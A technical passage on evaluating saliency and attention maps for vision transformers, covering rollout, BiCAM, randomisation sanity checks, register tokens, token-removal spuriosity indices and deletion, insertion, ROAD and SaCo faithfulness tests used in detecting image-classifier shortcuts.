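The margin is 1 and the confidence in "horse" is 0.73. The sky has the highest weight in the attention map and the tag has the lowest, although the sky's value vector adds nothing to the margin and the tag alone produces the answer "horse".

The sky's negative influence score needs explaining, since its contribution is zero. When someone deletes a token, the weights of the others grow to fill the gap. The fall in margin is therefore

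$$m-m_{-k}=\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,(s_k-m).$$

Deleting the sky multiplies the other two weights by 2.5, so the margin rises from 1 to 2.5. A token with a large weight can therefore have a nonzero influence score without supporting or opposing the class, because removing it increases the weights of the other tokens.

Attention weights do not depend on which class is being explained, so an image's attention map is the same for "horse" as for "car". In a real network with many layers, each token has already mixed with others before the last layer, so a weight on the sky's token may reflect information that came from the tag. The class token also carries information forward from earlier layers through residual connections, and the last layer's attention map does not show where that information came from.

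Attention rollout deals with the mixing. If $A^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, rollout multiplies the layers together:

$$R=\tilde{A}^{(L)}\cdots\tilde{A}^{(2)}\tilde{A}^{(1)},\qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(A^{(l)}+I\big).$$

The class token's row of $R$ is the map. The identity matrix stands for the residual connection, and the factor of one half assumes that each token keeps half of its old content in every layer, though nothing in training enforces this. Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the class. In the example it gives the sky 0.30, the car 0.15 and the tag 0.05, which is the same wrong order. Su and Luo (2026) add in *What Helps—and What Hurts* that rollout often makes tokens look almost equally important, as expected from repeated averaging.

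### Adding the class to the attention map

Several methods repair these omissions by combining attention with gradients or relevance. Su and Luo's version, BiCAM, scores token $k$ as

$$M_k=\sum_l\sum_h a_k^{(l,h)}\,\big(v_k^{(l,h)}\cdot g_c^{(l,h)}\big),$$

where $g_c^{(l,h)}$ is the slope of the class logit with respect to what head $h$ in layer $l$ passes to the class token. The value vector and the class are now both in the formula. Applied to the margin in the example, it gives the contributions 0, −3 and 4, so the tag comes first.

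Unlike most related methods, BiCAM keeps negative scores. In a photograph with an elephant and a zebra, the scores for the class "tusker" are positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra. They reverse for the class "zebra", which raw attention could not show.

These scores are still slopes. Su and Luo state that a negative value marks a direction in which a tiny change lowers the class score, and that it does not show what would happen if the token were absent. In the example, deleting the sky, the car or the tag changes the margin by 1.5, 4.7 and −4.3 respectively. These changes can't be worked out from the contributions alone, because the contributions leave out the growth of the other weights.

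The map also depends heavily on the method's settings. BiCAM adds up the last eight of twelve layers and softens the attention weights with a "temperature" of 2, although the model uses 1. Su and Luo measured the overlap between the map and the labelled objects on PASCAL VOC 2012, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The overlap was 0.37 with their settings, 0.28 with all twelve layers, and 0.11 with the model's own temperature. They chose the settings that placed the map best on the object, even though all twelve layers and a temperature of 3 scored slightly better on their deletion test. Tuning a map to land on the object is a poor idea when looking for shortcuts, because the cue may lie somewhere else.

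### The randomisation checks and their critics

By 2018 researchers had many saliency methods and often chose among them by how good the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map of a medical scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

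The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a junco after several blocks of the network were randomised, because both methods multiply by the input image. But the signs of the scores scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation between the signed maps from before and after randomisation fell to about zero. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reported that relevance maps also kept the shape of a bird after several blocks were randomised.

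Researchers still use these checks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls them the bare minimum an explanation method has to satisfy, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) repeats the criticism of guided backpropagation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first test to maps from a new transformer design.

Critics accept that a map should depend on the model but dispute what the tests measure. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply showing that Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that its maps respond to randomisation when they are computed without multiplying by the input.

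Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of pictures. When a picture contains one digit on an empty background, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, so its map can look like a trained network's without any fault in the method. They therefore built tasks with a known answer. In one, they placed two small photographs from different groups of classes side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation marked both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. They concluded that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient over guided backpropagation. Their results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, but not how reliably it does, because they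 judged the maps by eye on selected examples.

Binder and colleagues found a flaw in the scoring. One of the usual measures of similarity between two maps is SSIM, which multiplies two fractions for each patch of the picture. The first compares the maps' average values there. The second is

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B)+c}{\text{var}(A)+\text{var}(B)+c},$$

where the covariance of maps $A$ and $B$ measures how far their values rise and fall together, and $c$ is a small constant. If a method produces fresh random noise every time, the covariance is about zero, and so is the whole product. The noise then counts as perfectly sensitive to the model. This favours gradient maps, which are noisy in deep networks.

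A faithful map may also stay much the same after randomisation if the model's outputs barely change. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals because the network has connections that bypass the layer. In their occlusion test, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did better than the gradient methods that score best in the randomisation tests. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map depends on the model, not to rank the maps that do.

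Passing is therefore weak evidence in a search for shortcuts. Random noise can pass. Raw attention should generally pass too, because attention weights depend on the model's parameters, but in the sports car example it ranks the decisive tag last.

### Outlier tokens and registers

Attention maps of many large vision transformers contain bright spots on empty sky or blank walls. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these spots to outlier tokens, whose vectors are about ten times as long as those of other tokens. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, these tokens made up 2.4 per cent of the total. They appeared at about layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

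To find out what the outlier tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. The models identified a token's position in the image 42 per cent of the time from an ordinary token and 23 per cent of the time from an outlier. Outliers were much better for classifying the whole image, with 79 per cent accuracy on a collection of aircraft photographs, compared with 17 per cent for ordinary tokens. They infer that the network learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

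They then added register tokens, where the network could store this information instead and which it discards at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from the attention maps of a smaller DINOv2 model, and they used four in their main experiments. Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the score of a program that locates objects without labels from 35 to 55 per cent on PASCAL VOC 2007. Adding them to OpenCLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, lowered the program's score slightly, from 39 to 37 per cent.

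In shortcut detection, an outlier is likely to be a false alarm. A bright patch of sky may mean that the network uses the sky as evidence, or only that it stores information there. Deleting the patch before the first layer helps to tell which. If the network only stores information there, it can probably use another blank patch instead, and its answer should barely change. Deleting the patch's token in a late layer would test something different, because by then the token may hold information from the horse or the tag. Even then, stored information need not affect the answer. When Parodi and colleagues swapped DINOv3's registers between pictures, accuracy stayed the same.

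Recent work makes outliers harder to rule out. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with more models and found tokens in DINOv2-L that dominated the attention map but had vectors of ordinary length, so checking vector length misses some of the spots. They also found outliers in small models, including the smallest DeiT-III they show, so a model's small size doesn't rule them out. The original DINO had none in either study.

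*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to correct the outliers in existing models without retraining, by finding the neurons that create them and editing those neurons' activity while the model runs. This slightly alters the model, so an analyst should check that its predictions match the original's before drawing conclusions from its maps.

### How closely the cheap maps match removal

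Kang and colleagues also calculated the Token Spuriosity Index from attention maps and from Grad-CAM, which take less compute than removal, using the same method and boxes. They then measured the Pearson correlation between each of these indices and the removal index across all images in a set. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

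| Pictures and index | Attention, supervised | Attention, DINO | Attention, MAE | Grad-CAM, supervised | Grad-CAM, DINO | Grad-CAM, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models correct, A-TSI | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All models correct, M-TSI | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| At least one wrong, A-TSI | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| At least one wrong, M-TSI | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

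The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two indices have in common. For A-TSI on the correctly classified pictures, the attention and removal indices share 65 per cent of their variation in DINO, 11 per cent in MAE and 5 per cent in the supervised model. The Grad-CAM and removal indices share less than 1 per cent in all three models.

Kang and colleagues conclude that attention may be a suitable stand-in in models like DINO but not in the other two, and that Grad-CAM is unsuitable in all three. They tested only one model of each kind, so the result for DINO may not carry over to other models trained the same way. Outlier tokens probably don't explain the poor results, since Kang and colleagues did not see them in these models.

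The high correlations may overstate the agreement between the maps, because both indices use the same box. On correctly classified pictures, A-TSI from removal rises with object size. If A-TSI from attention does too, the indices will correlate even when the maps differ at every token. Comparing the maps token by token within each picture would avoid this problem.

Two highly correlated indices can also disagree about which pictures are suspicious when the same threshold is used for both. If the attention index is always half the removal index, the correlation is 1, but a picture with a removal index of 1.5 has an attention index of 0.75 and no longer counts as suspicious.

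Low correlations may understate the agreement. A few very large ratios can dominate a Pearson correlation, and Grad-CAM is prone to producing them because it sets negative scores to zero, which can leave the total inside the box, the ratio's denominator, close to zero. A rank correlation would show whether this happened.

We can't tell from these figures which map is right, and two maps can agree because both make the same mistake. If we want to know whether deleting one token changes the answer, removal is right by definition, and any map that disagrees with it is wrong. But if either of two watermark tokens is enough to produce the answer, leave-one-out scores both at zero. An attention map that marks them would then be more useful, even though marking them lowers its correlation with the leave-one-out map.

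### Attention in place of a bounding box

Drawing boxes takes a lot of work, so Kang and colleagues also tried an index that doesn't need them. They kept the influence scores from removal but defined the inside region as the 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 tokens with the most attention. They then correlated this index with the one based on boxes and reported the best case.

On correctly classified pictures, the correlations for A-TSI were 0.68 for the supervised model, 0.79 for DINO and 0.84 for MAE. For M-TSI they were 0.49, 0.20 and 0.43. On misclassified pictures, the correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 for A-TSI and from 0.44 to 0.57 for M-TSI. Kang and colleagues see some promise in A-TSI when no annotations exist, but advise caution.

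The numbers warrant caution because choosing the best case requires the boxes that the method is supposed to replace. Both versions of the index also use the same influence scores, which raises the correlation.

A worse problem is that using attention to locate the object can hide the cue the index should find. In the earlier example with a 36-token box, a watermark token outside the box scored 0.10, the highest score on the object was 0.04, and M-TSI was 2.5. If the model attends strongly to the watermark, the watermark is counted as part of the object. The highest score inside the object region is then 0.10 and the highest outside is at most 0.04, so M-TSI drops to 0.4 or less and the picture looks safe. An index built this way measures how far influence and attention disagree. It doesn't measure whether the model relies on the right part of the picture, because it doesn't use the object's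 actual location.

### Training attention to predict removal

A single attention map may be a poor guide, but a transformer has many heads, and some may track the effect of removal better than others. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) used removal to learn which heads to rely on. This is a different group from the one that developed the Token Spuriosity Index. They worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text.

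Their method, vStream, first groups similar image tokens into regions, typically 16 to 128 per picture. For each region $k$ it records the average attention that every head pays to the region while the model writes a passage of text. This gives a list of numbers $f_k$, one per head, and the predicted effect of removing the region is

$$\hat{\Delta}_k=w\cdot f_k.$$

A model with 32 layers of 36 heads needs 1,152 weights in $w$. To fit them, the group blocked attention to random combinations of regions, measured how much the probability of the model's own text dropped, and chose the weights whose predictions correlated best with the measured drops. With 32 combinations for each of 2,000 examples, training took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

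On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, plain averaged attention scored 0.40 at predicting the effects of real ablations, compared with 0.31 for random scores. The trained version scored 0.72, about the same as a relevance method adapted to attention (0.71), and took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 2.6 seconds for the relevance method. So the attention weights contain information about the effects of removal, but simply averaging the heads loses most of it.

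The method has not been shown to work for image classifiers, and shortcuts would be a hard case for it. It gives each head one fixed weight and still ignores the value vectors. In a model with a single head, the sky with attention 0.6 would always get six times the score of the tag with 0.1, however much each affected the prediction. Having more heads makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. The group also trained only on examples that the model answered correctly, so the weights may be less accurate for wrong answers. A rare watermark contributes little to the training, so the method's predictions could be good on average and still miss it. Anyone adapting the method should therefore test it against real removals on pictures that contain the suspected cue.

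### Using a cheap map to choose what to remove

A gradient saliency map scores each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image with one backward pass, whereas removing the pixels one at a time would take more than 50,000 runs. The map can therefore pick out thin lettering that covers only part of a token. It also takes so little compute that an analyst can make one for every image in a collection.

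These advantages make saliency and attention maps useful for proposing regions to remove. If a map marks two opposite corners, which no sliding block would cover together, removing both at once takes one extra run. It is still necessary to remove some regions that the map leaves blank, because the search would otherwise miss any shortcut the map fails to mark.

When the cheap map and the influence map disagree about a region, the pattern of disagreement suggests what to try next:

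| Cheap map | Influence score | Possible reasons | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near zero | Another region carries the same cue, or the token is an outlier | Remove all similar regions together |
| Near zero | High | The slope is flat, the token has little attention but a powerful value vector, or the filler changed the answer | Repeat with another filler, or drop the token |
| High | Clearly negative | The region supports another class, or it was diluting other tokens | Score the competing class, then put a neutral patch in the region |
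| Near zero | Near zero | The region is irrelevant, or the object hides its effect | Remove the object and score the region again |

For a large collection, it is worth first making both kinds of map for a few hundred pictures. If the faster index ranks most of the pictures with the highest removal index near the top, it can screen the rest, and only the pictures it selects need the full 197 runs. With correlations like those of the supervised model, this screening would probably discard many of the pictures that most need checking.

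## Testing whether a map is faithful to the model

When an influence map and an attention map disagree about a picture, comparing them cannot show which one is wrong. Researchers usually test each map by removing regions in order of their rank on the map and tracking the model's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. But the result also depends on what fills the removed regions, the order of removal and how much is removed at once. The test also favors maps that were themselves made by removing regions.

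### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two standard tests alongside RISE. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Choose a class, usually the predicted one, and rank the picture's $n$ regions from the highest score to the lowest.

2. Replace the top region with a filler, run the model and record its confidence in the class.

3. Replace the next region as well, record the confidence again, and continue until only filler is left.

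4. Average the $n$ confidences. This is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of the picture removed, and a lower area is better.

The insertion test starts from a picture made entirely of filler and restores the regions in the same order, so a higher area is better. If $N$ is the set of all regions, $T_k$ the top $k$ of them and $u(S)$ the confidence when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the two areas are

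$$\text{Del}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}u(N\setminus T_k),\qquad \text{Ins}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}u(T_k).$$

A third test runs deletion twice, first from the top of the ranking and then from the bottom, and subtracts the first area from the second. A faithful map should give a large difference, because confidence should stay high for longer when unimportant regions are removed first.

The gap is almost the same as insertion minus deletion. Removing the $k$ lowest-ranked regions leaves the top $n-k$ visible, which is also a step in the insertion test. With the same filler throughout, the two measures differ by $[u(N)-u(\varnothing)]/n$, or at most about 0.005 for 196 tokens.

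Suppose a picture has four patches, and the model's confidence in "horse" starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.4 if the copyright tag is visible, 0.3 if the head is and 0.1 if the grass is. The sky adds nothing. One map ranks the patches correctly, and another moves the tag to last place. Removing the patches one at a time in the correct order gives confidences of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.225. The second map's order gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.425.

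| Order of the patches | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion, least important first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, head, grass, sky | 0.225 | 0.775 | 0.575 | 0.35 |
| Head, grass, sky, tag | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.375 | −0.05 |
| Random, on average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The map that misses the tag does worse than a random order, although it ranks the other three patches correctly.

In this example, deletion and insertion give the same information because the patches' effects add up. They differ when patches are redundant. If either half of a watermark is enough for the answer, the insertion curve rises as soon as one half appears, but the deletion curve falls only when both are gone. Insertion therefore rewards a map for finding regions that are sufficient for the answer, while deletion rewards it for finding every region that must be removed to change the answer.

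### When noise scores well

A map can have a low deletion area without having found the important regions. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) ran the deletion and insertion tests on 3,000 ImageNet pictures with VGG16, a convolutional network. Of the methods tested, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion area, at 0.039, but the worst insertion area, at 0.098. Grad-CAM scored 0.102 for deletion and 0.453 for insertion. A likely reason is that Integrated Gradients gives high scores to scattered pixels, and scattered gaps disrupt a convolutional network whatever they cover. In the insertion test, restoring the same pixels on a black background produces nothing recognisable.

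Wu, Kang and colleagues found the same reversal with vision transformers in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024). Integrated Gradients did best on three measures that remove the most important pixels first and worst on one that removes the least important first.

They also tested random maps, which contain no information about the model. On the older removal measures, random maps did about as well as several published methods and better than some. In one picture of a linnet, removing the top 30 per cent of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether a relevance method, raw attention or random numbers set the order. Confidence could fall very little after that, so all three maps got similar scores.

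The gap between the two orders is less vulnerable to this. A random ranking gives the same expected curve whether parts are removed from its top or its bottom, so its expected gap is zero for any model and any filler. But a map that only marks the middle of the picture can have a large gap, because objects in ImageNet images tend to be there.

### ROAR, ROAD and SaCo

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to stop unfamiliar fillers from distorting the result. It replaces the top-ranked pixels, say 30 per cent, in every training and test picture with a mean colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on pictures containing the filler, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. Repeating this for several percentages gives a curve, which can be compared with a baseline from a random ranking.

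However, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may have little to do with what the original network used. Suppose a network recognises horses by the copyright tag alone and a map marks the tag in every picture. Once the tags are removed, the new network learns to recognise the horses themselves and remains accurate, so ROAR would give a perfectly faithful map a poor score. ROAR is therefore a bad test for finding shortcuts, because the object is usually still in the picture as an alternative cue.

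The new network can also learn from the shape of the removed regions. If a map always marks horses along their outline, a horse-shaped grey patch predicts the label. Parts of the labelled object can have negative scores, as the muzzle did in the donkey example, so removing the highest-scoring regions first may leave enough of the object for the new network to recognise.

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", deals with the holes and avoids retraining. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. Where the neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together:

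$$x_p=\sum_{q\,\text{next to}\,p} w_q x_q+\text{noise},$$

where the weights $w_q$ add up to one. The colours run smoothly across the gap, so the outline of the mask is harder to see.

This also makes scattered removal much less effective. If a map marks isolated pixels, filling them in from their neighbours restores nearly the same colours, and the picture hardly changes. A large gap becomes a smooth smear, unlike the photographs the original network was trained on. ROAD reduces the information that the mask leaks, but it cannot guarantee that the filler is neutral.

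Wu and colleagues designed the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, SaCo, to solve a different problem. Deletion removes regions cumulatively, so by the time it reaches the low-ranked ones, the rest of the picture has gone. SaCo instead divides the pixels into $K$ equal groups by rank, usually ten, and removes each group separately from the complete picture, filling it with the picture's own mean colour. Let $s_i$ be the total salience of group $i$ and $d_i$ the fall in confidence when it is missing. The coefficient compares every pair of groups:

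$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|},\qquad \sigma_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } d_i\ge d_j,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each pair of groups raises the map's score if the more salient group matters at least as much as the other, and lowers it otherwise. Pairs with a bigger difference in salience carry more weight. The final score lies between −1 and 1.

In the four-patch example, suppose the map that misses the tag gives the head a salience of 10, the grass 6, the sky 3 and the tag 1. The three pairs without the tag are in the right order and contribute 4, 7 and 3, while the three with the tag are in the wrong order and contribute −9, −5 and −2. The sum is −2 and the total weight is 30, so $F$ is −0.07, about what a random map would get.

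Random maps scored close to zero on all three of Wu and colleagues' datasets, as they should. On ImageNet, averaged over three vision transformers, last-layer attention scored 0.18 and attention rollout scored 0.25. Adding gradients raised the last-layer score to 0.38, and combining gradients with all layers gave 0.46. This fits the argument that attention weights alone leave out the class and the value vectors.

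Wu and colleagues also found that SaCo's rankings of pictures correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.22) with those of four older measures. They conclude that SaCo measures something the others don't. Noise in SaCo's scores for individual pictures would also produce low correlations, so the correlations are weak evidence for their conclusion.

SaCo leaves several problems unsolved. It still uses a coloured filler. It checks only the order of the effects, so any map that ranks the groups correctly scores 1, whether it makes the tag slightly or a hundred times more salient than the head. If no single group changes confidence, every comparison counts as a success and every map scores 1. If the two halves of a redundant watermark fall into different groups, removing either group alone has no effect.

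The SaCo score also depends on the number of groups. With ten groups, each covers the area of about 20 tokens, so a small tag is grouped with a lot of unrelated material. With five groups, a method called ATTCAT scored 0.32 and the relevance method Transformer Attribution scored 0.57. With 20 groups, ATTCAT scored 0.36 and Transformer Attribution 0.29. SaCo scores for only one group size can therefore rank two methods in the wrong order for the size of cue that matters.

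### The masking test against Grad-CAM

Kang and colleagues used a short version of the deletion test to support their influence maps. On the 26,317 pictures that all three of their models classified correctly, they masked the tokens ranked highest by either the influence map or Grad-CAM, and compared how much confidence in the correct class fell on average.

| Tokens masked | Supervised, influence | Supervised, Grad-CAM | DINO, influence | DINO, Grad-CAM | MAE, influence | MAE, Grad-CAM |
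|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The influence ranking did better every time. Kang and colleagues conclude that it identifies the tokens critical to the decision more precisely than Grad-CAM does.

The first row is no evidence for this. If the test removes one token in the same way as the influence scores do and measures the same confidence, the top token must give the largest fall. In symbols, if $k^*$ is the token with the highest influence score and $j$ is any other map's first choice, then

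$$\Delta_{k^*}=\max_k \Delta_k\ \ge\ \Delta_j$$

for every picture. The influence map cannot lose to Grad-CAM, to attention or to any other method. It would win just as surely in a model that responded to missing tokens in some absurd way, because the scoring and the test would both record the same absurd response.

With 20 tokens, the influence map could in principle do worse than another map, because tokens interact. If their separate effects simply added up, the 20 highest scores would again give the largest possible fall for any set of 20. The last row therefore shows that interactions were not strong enough to cancel this advantage. It gives little evidence of whether the scores would hold up if regions were removed in another way.

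The test also leaves out the most informative comparisons. It has no random ranking, so we can't tell how much confidence the models would lose if 20 random tokens were removed. It has no ranking from an edge detector or from distance to the centre, either of which might find much of the object without using the model. Grad-CAM is also a weak baseline for a vision transformer. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on ViT-B/16, and Grad-CAM had the lowest insertion-minus-deletion score, 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the next lowest.

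Kang and colleagues' second check avoids the circularity because it disturbs the picture in a different way, by adding random noise. They took 4,375 pictures from 20 classes and used existing masks of the core regions to add noise first to the core region and then to everything else. They divided the confidence lost from noise outside the core region by the confidence lost from noise inside it to get a noise spuriosity index, which they compared with the Token Spuriosity Index. They counted the two indices as agreeing on a picture if both were above 1 or neither was.

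For A-TSI, the indices agreed on 59.5 per cent of pictures with the supervised model, 79.5 per cent with DINO and 65.8 per cent with MAE. For M-TSI, they agreed on 62.9, 77.3 and 67.0 per cent. Kang and colleagues describe this as broadly consistent, but they do not compare it with chance. Two unrelated indices that each flag a fifth of the pictures would agree on 68 per cent of them, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. If each flagged a tenth, they would agree on 82 per cent. The observed agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many pictures each index flagged. A chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa would show whether the indices agree more than chance predicts.

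### Rankings from recent benchmarks

Su and Luo compared four methods for vision transformers: rollout, AG-CAM (which combines attention with gradients), a relevance method and their own BiCAM. They set all 196 patches to zero one at a time, starting from the top of each method's ranking in one test and from the bottom in another. Each of the VOC and COCO pictures they used contains objects from at least two classes.

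| Gap between the two orders | Attention rollout | Relevance propagation | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, several objects | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, several objects | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

Rollout falls further behind when there are several objects, as expected, because its map is the same for every class. The other three methods all use the class, and their gaps grow. This is good evidence against using rollout to explain a particular answer for an image with several objects.

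The difference between AG-CAM and BiCAM on ImageNet is much less informative. BiCAM has the larger gap, but its lead comes entirely from the test that removes unimportant patches first. When the most important patches were removed first, AG-CAM did slightly better, with an area of 0.161 compared with 0.165. Someone looking for the few regions the model needs for its answer might reasonably prefer AG-CAM.

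A test with a single filler can't show whether the methods would rank the same with another. Schinagl and colleagues repeated their comparison on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with black, grey and blurred fillers. For ViT-B/16, the order of the methods by insertion minus deletion was the same with all three. For ViT-B/32, which cuts the picture into larger patches, the order changed. The basic form of their own method, AHA, came third of nine with black, second with grey and first with blur.

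The choice of filler also changes every score. A method called TIS, which scores regions by dropping random sets of tokens, had a deletion area of 0.121 on ViT-B/16 with black, 0.133 with grey and 0.173 with blur. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with black. TIS did better with every filler, but someone who compared its blur score from one study with the black score for Integrated Gradients from another would wrongly rank Integrated Gradients first.

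The choice of test can matter even more. MDA searches each picture for the order of patches that does best on deletion and insertion. AHA is a network trained in advance to produce maps that do well on the same two tests. Schinagl and colleagues compared both with TIS on ViT-B/16 in four ways:

| Test (higher is better) | TIS | MDA | AHA, basic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, average of three fillers | 0.496 | 0.456 | 0.473 |
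| Insertion minus deletion, MDA's own protocol | 0.565 | 0.624 | 0.716 |
| ROAD, least minus most important first | 0.543 | 0.498 | 0.555 |
| MAS, which also uses the size of the scores | 0.230 | 0.497 | 0.471 |

MDA's protocol uses 5,000 pictures that the model classifies with high confidence, with a blurred filler for insertion and a black one for deletion. MDA beats TIS under this protocol but loses to it in the first and third rows, so a method can lead on the test it was built for and fall behind on a similar one. Because the protocol changes both the pictures and the fillers, it is unclear from these figures which change matters.

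TIS's good scores on these tests are encouraging for token dropping. TIS makes its maps by dropping tokens, while the tests replace pixels, so the good scores can't come from using the same kind of removal in both. But TIS drops many tokens at once, so this doesn't show that leave-one-out scores would do equally well.

### Maps that create their own evidence

Methods that search for a high score can find one in ways that have nothing to do with the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated this by optimising the insertion test directly. Their method, EQO, gives each pixel a transparency $\alpha$ between 0 (filler) and 1 (original), and adjusts these values step by step to minimise

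$$-z_c\big(\alpha\odot x+(1-\alpha)\odot R\big)+\beta\,\Big|\sum_p\alpha_p-(1-q)\,n\Big|.$$

The first term rewards a high logit for class $c$ when the picture $x$ is blended with the filler $R$. The second term keeps the visible share of the picture close to $1-q$, where $\beta$ sets how strictly this is enforced and $n$ is now the number of pixels. EQO finds a mask for each of five values of $q$, nests the masks inside one another, and averages them into a map.

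The resulting maps had by far the highest insertion areas, 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, although they were fragmented and noisy. Zhang and McMillan then gave the optimiser an all-black image and a target class. The optimiser made the network predict that class in 94.7 per cent of cases on VGG16, 97.1 per cent on ResNet-50 and 99.5 per cent on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimiser must have created the evidence through the mask.

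They call the underlying problem pathway rerouting: the altered picture produces the right answer through different internal features from the ones that produced it originally. To measure this, they took the last block of feature channels in each convolutional network and switched off the channels that mattered most for the original picture, one after another, until the confidence had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. If $A$ is the normal insertion area and $A_{-S}$ the area without the channels, the ratio

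$$\rho=\frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

should be low when the map's score depends on the same features as the original prediction.

| Source of the map | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, VGG16 | $\rho$, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | $\rho$, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
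| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| EQO alone | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |

EQO's insertion score was about four-fifths as high after the channels responsible for the original prediction were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the low ratios for Grad-CAM and RISE are due to the particular channels removed.

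Zhang and McMillan's fix, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original picture. The version in the table reduced the success rate on black images to 0.1 per cent and still had a higher insertion area than Grad-CAM. Another version had an unremarkable $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16 but succeeded on 95.2 per cent of black images, so neither check is enough by itself.

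The evidence is weaker for transformers. Zhang and McMillan tested DeiT-Small by masking important tokens instead of channels. EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly below the 0.462 and 0.467 of two ordinary methods, though the black-image test still detected EQO. The ratio also depends on setting channels or tokens to zero, which can put a network in an unnatural state. It has no threshold above which a map counts as misleading.

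The ordinary deletion test also pointed to the problem. EQO had the worst deletion area of all the methods on both networks in the table, so reporting only insertion would have hidden the problem. Leave-one-out is much less prone to this kind of error because it makes a fixed set of removals and does not search for a mask. Methods such as MDA and AHA are more prone to it. Schinagl and colleagues train AHA on coarse regions with shifting boundaries to make it less likely to exploit single pixels, and a black-image test would help show whether that is enough.

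### Designing a fair test

1. Score with one kind of removal and test with another. If the scores come from dropped tokens, test them with grey patches, blurred patches and ROAD's filler. For a few important pictures, edit the region by hand.

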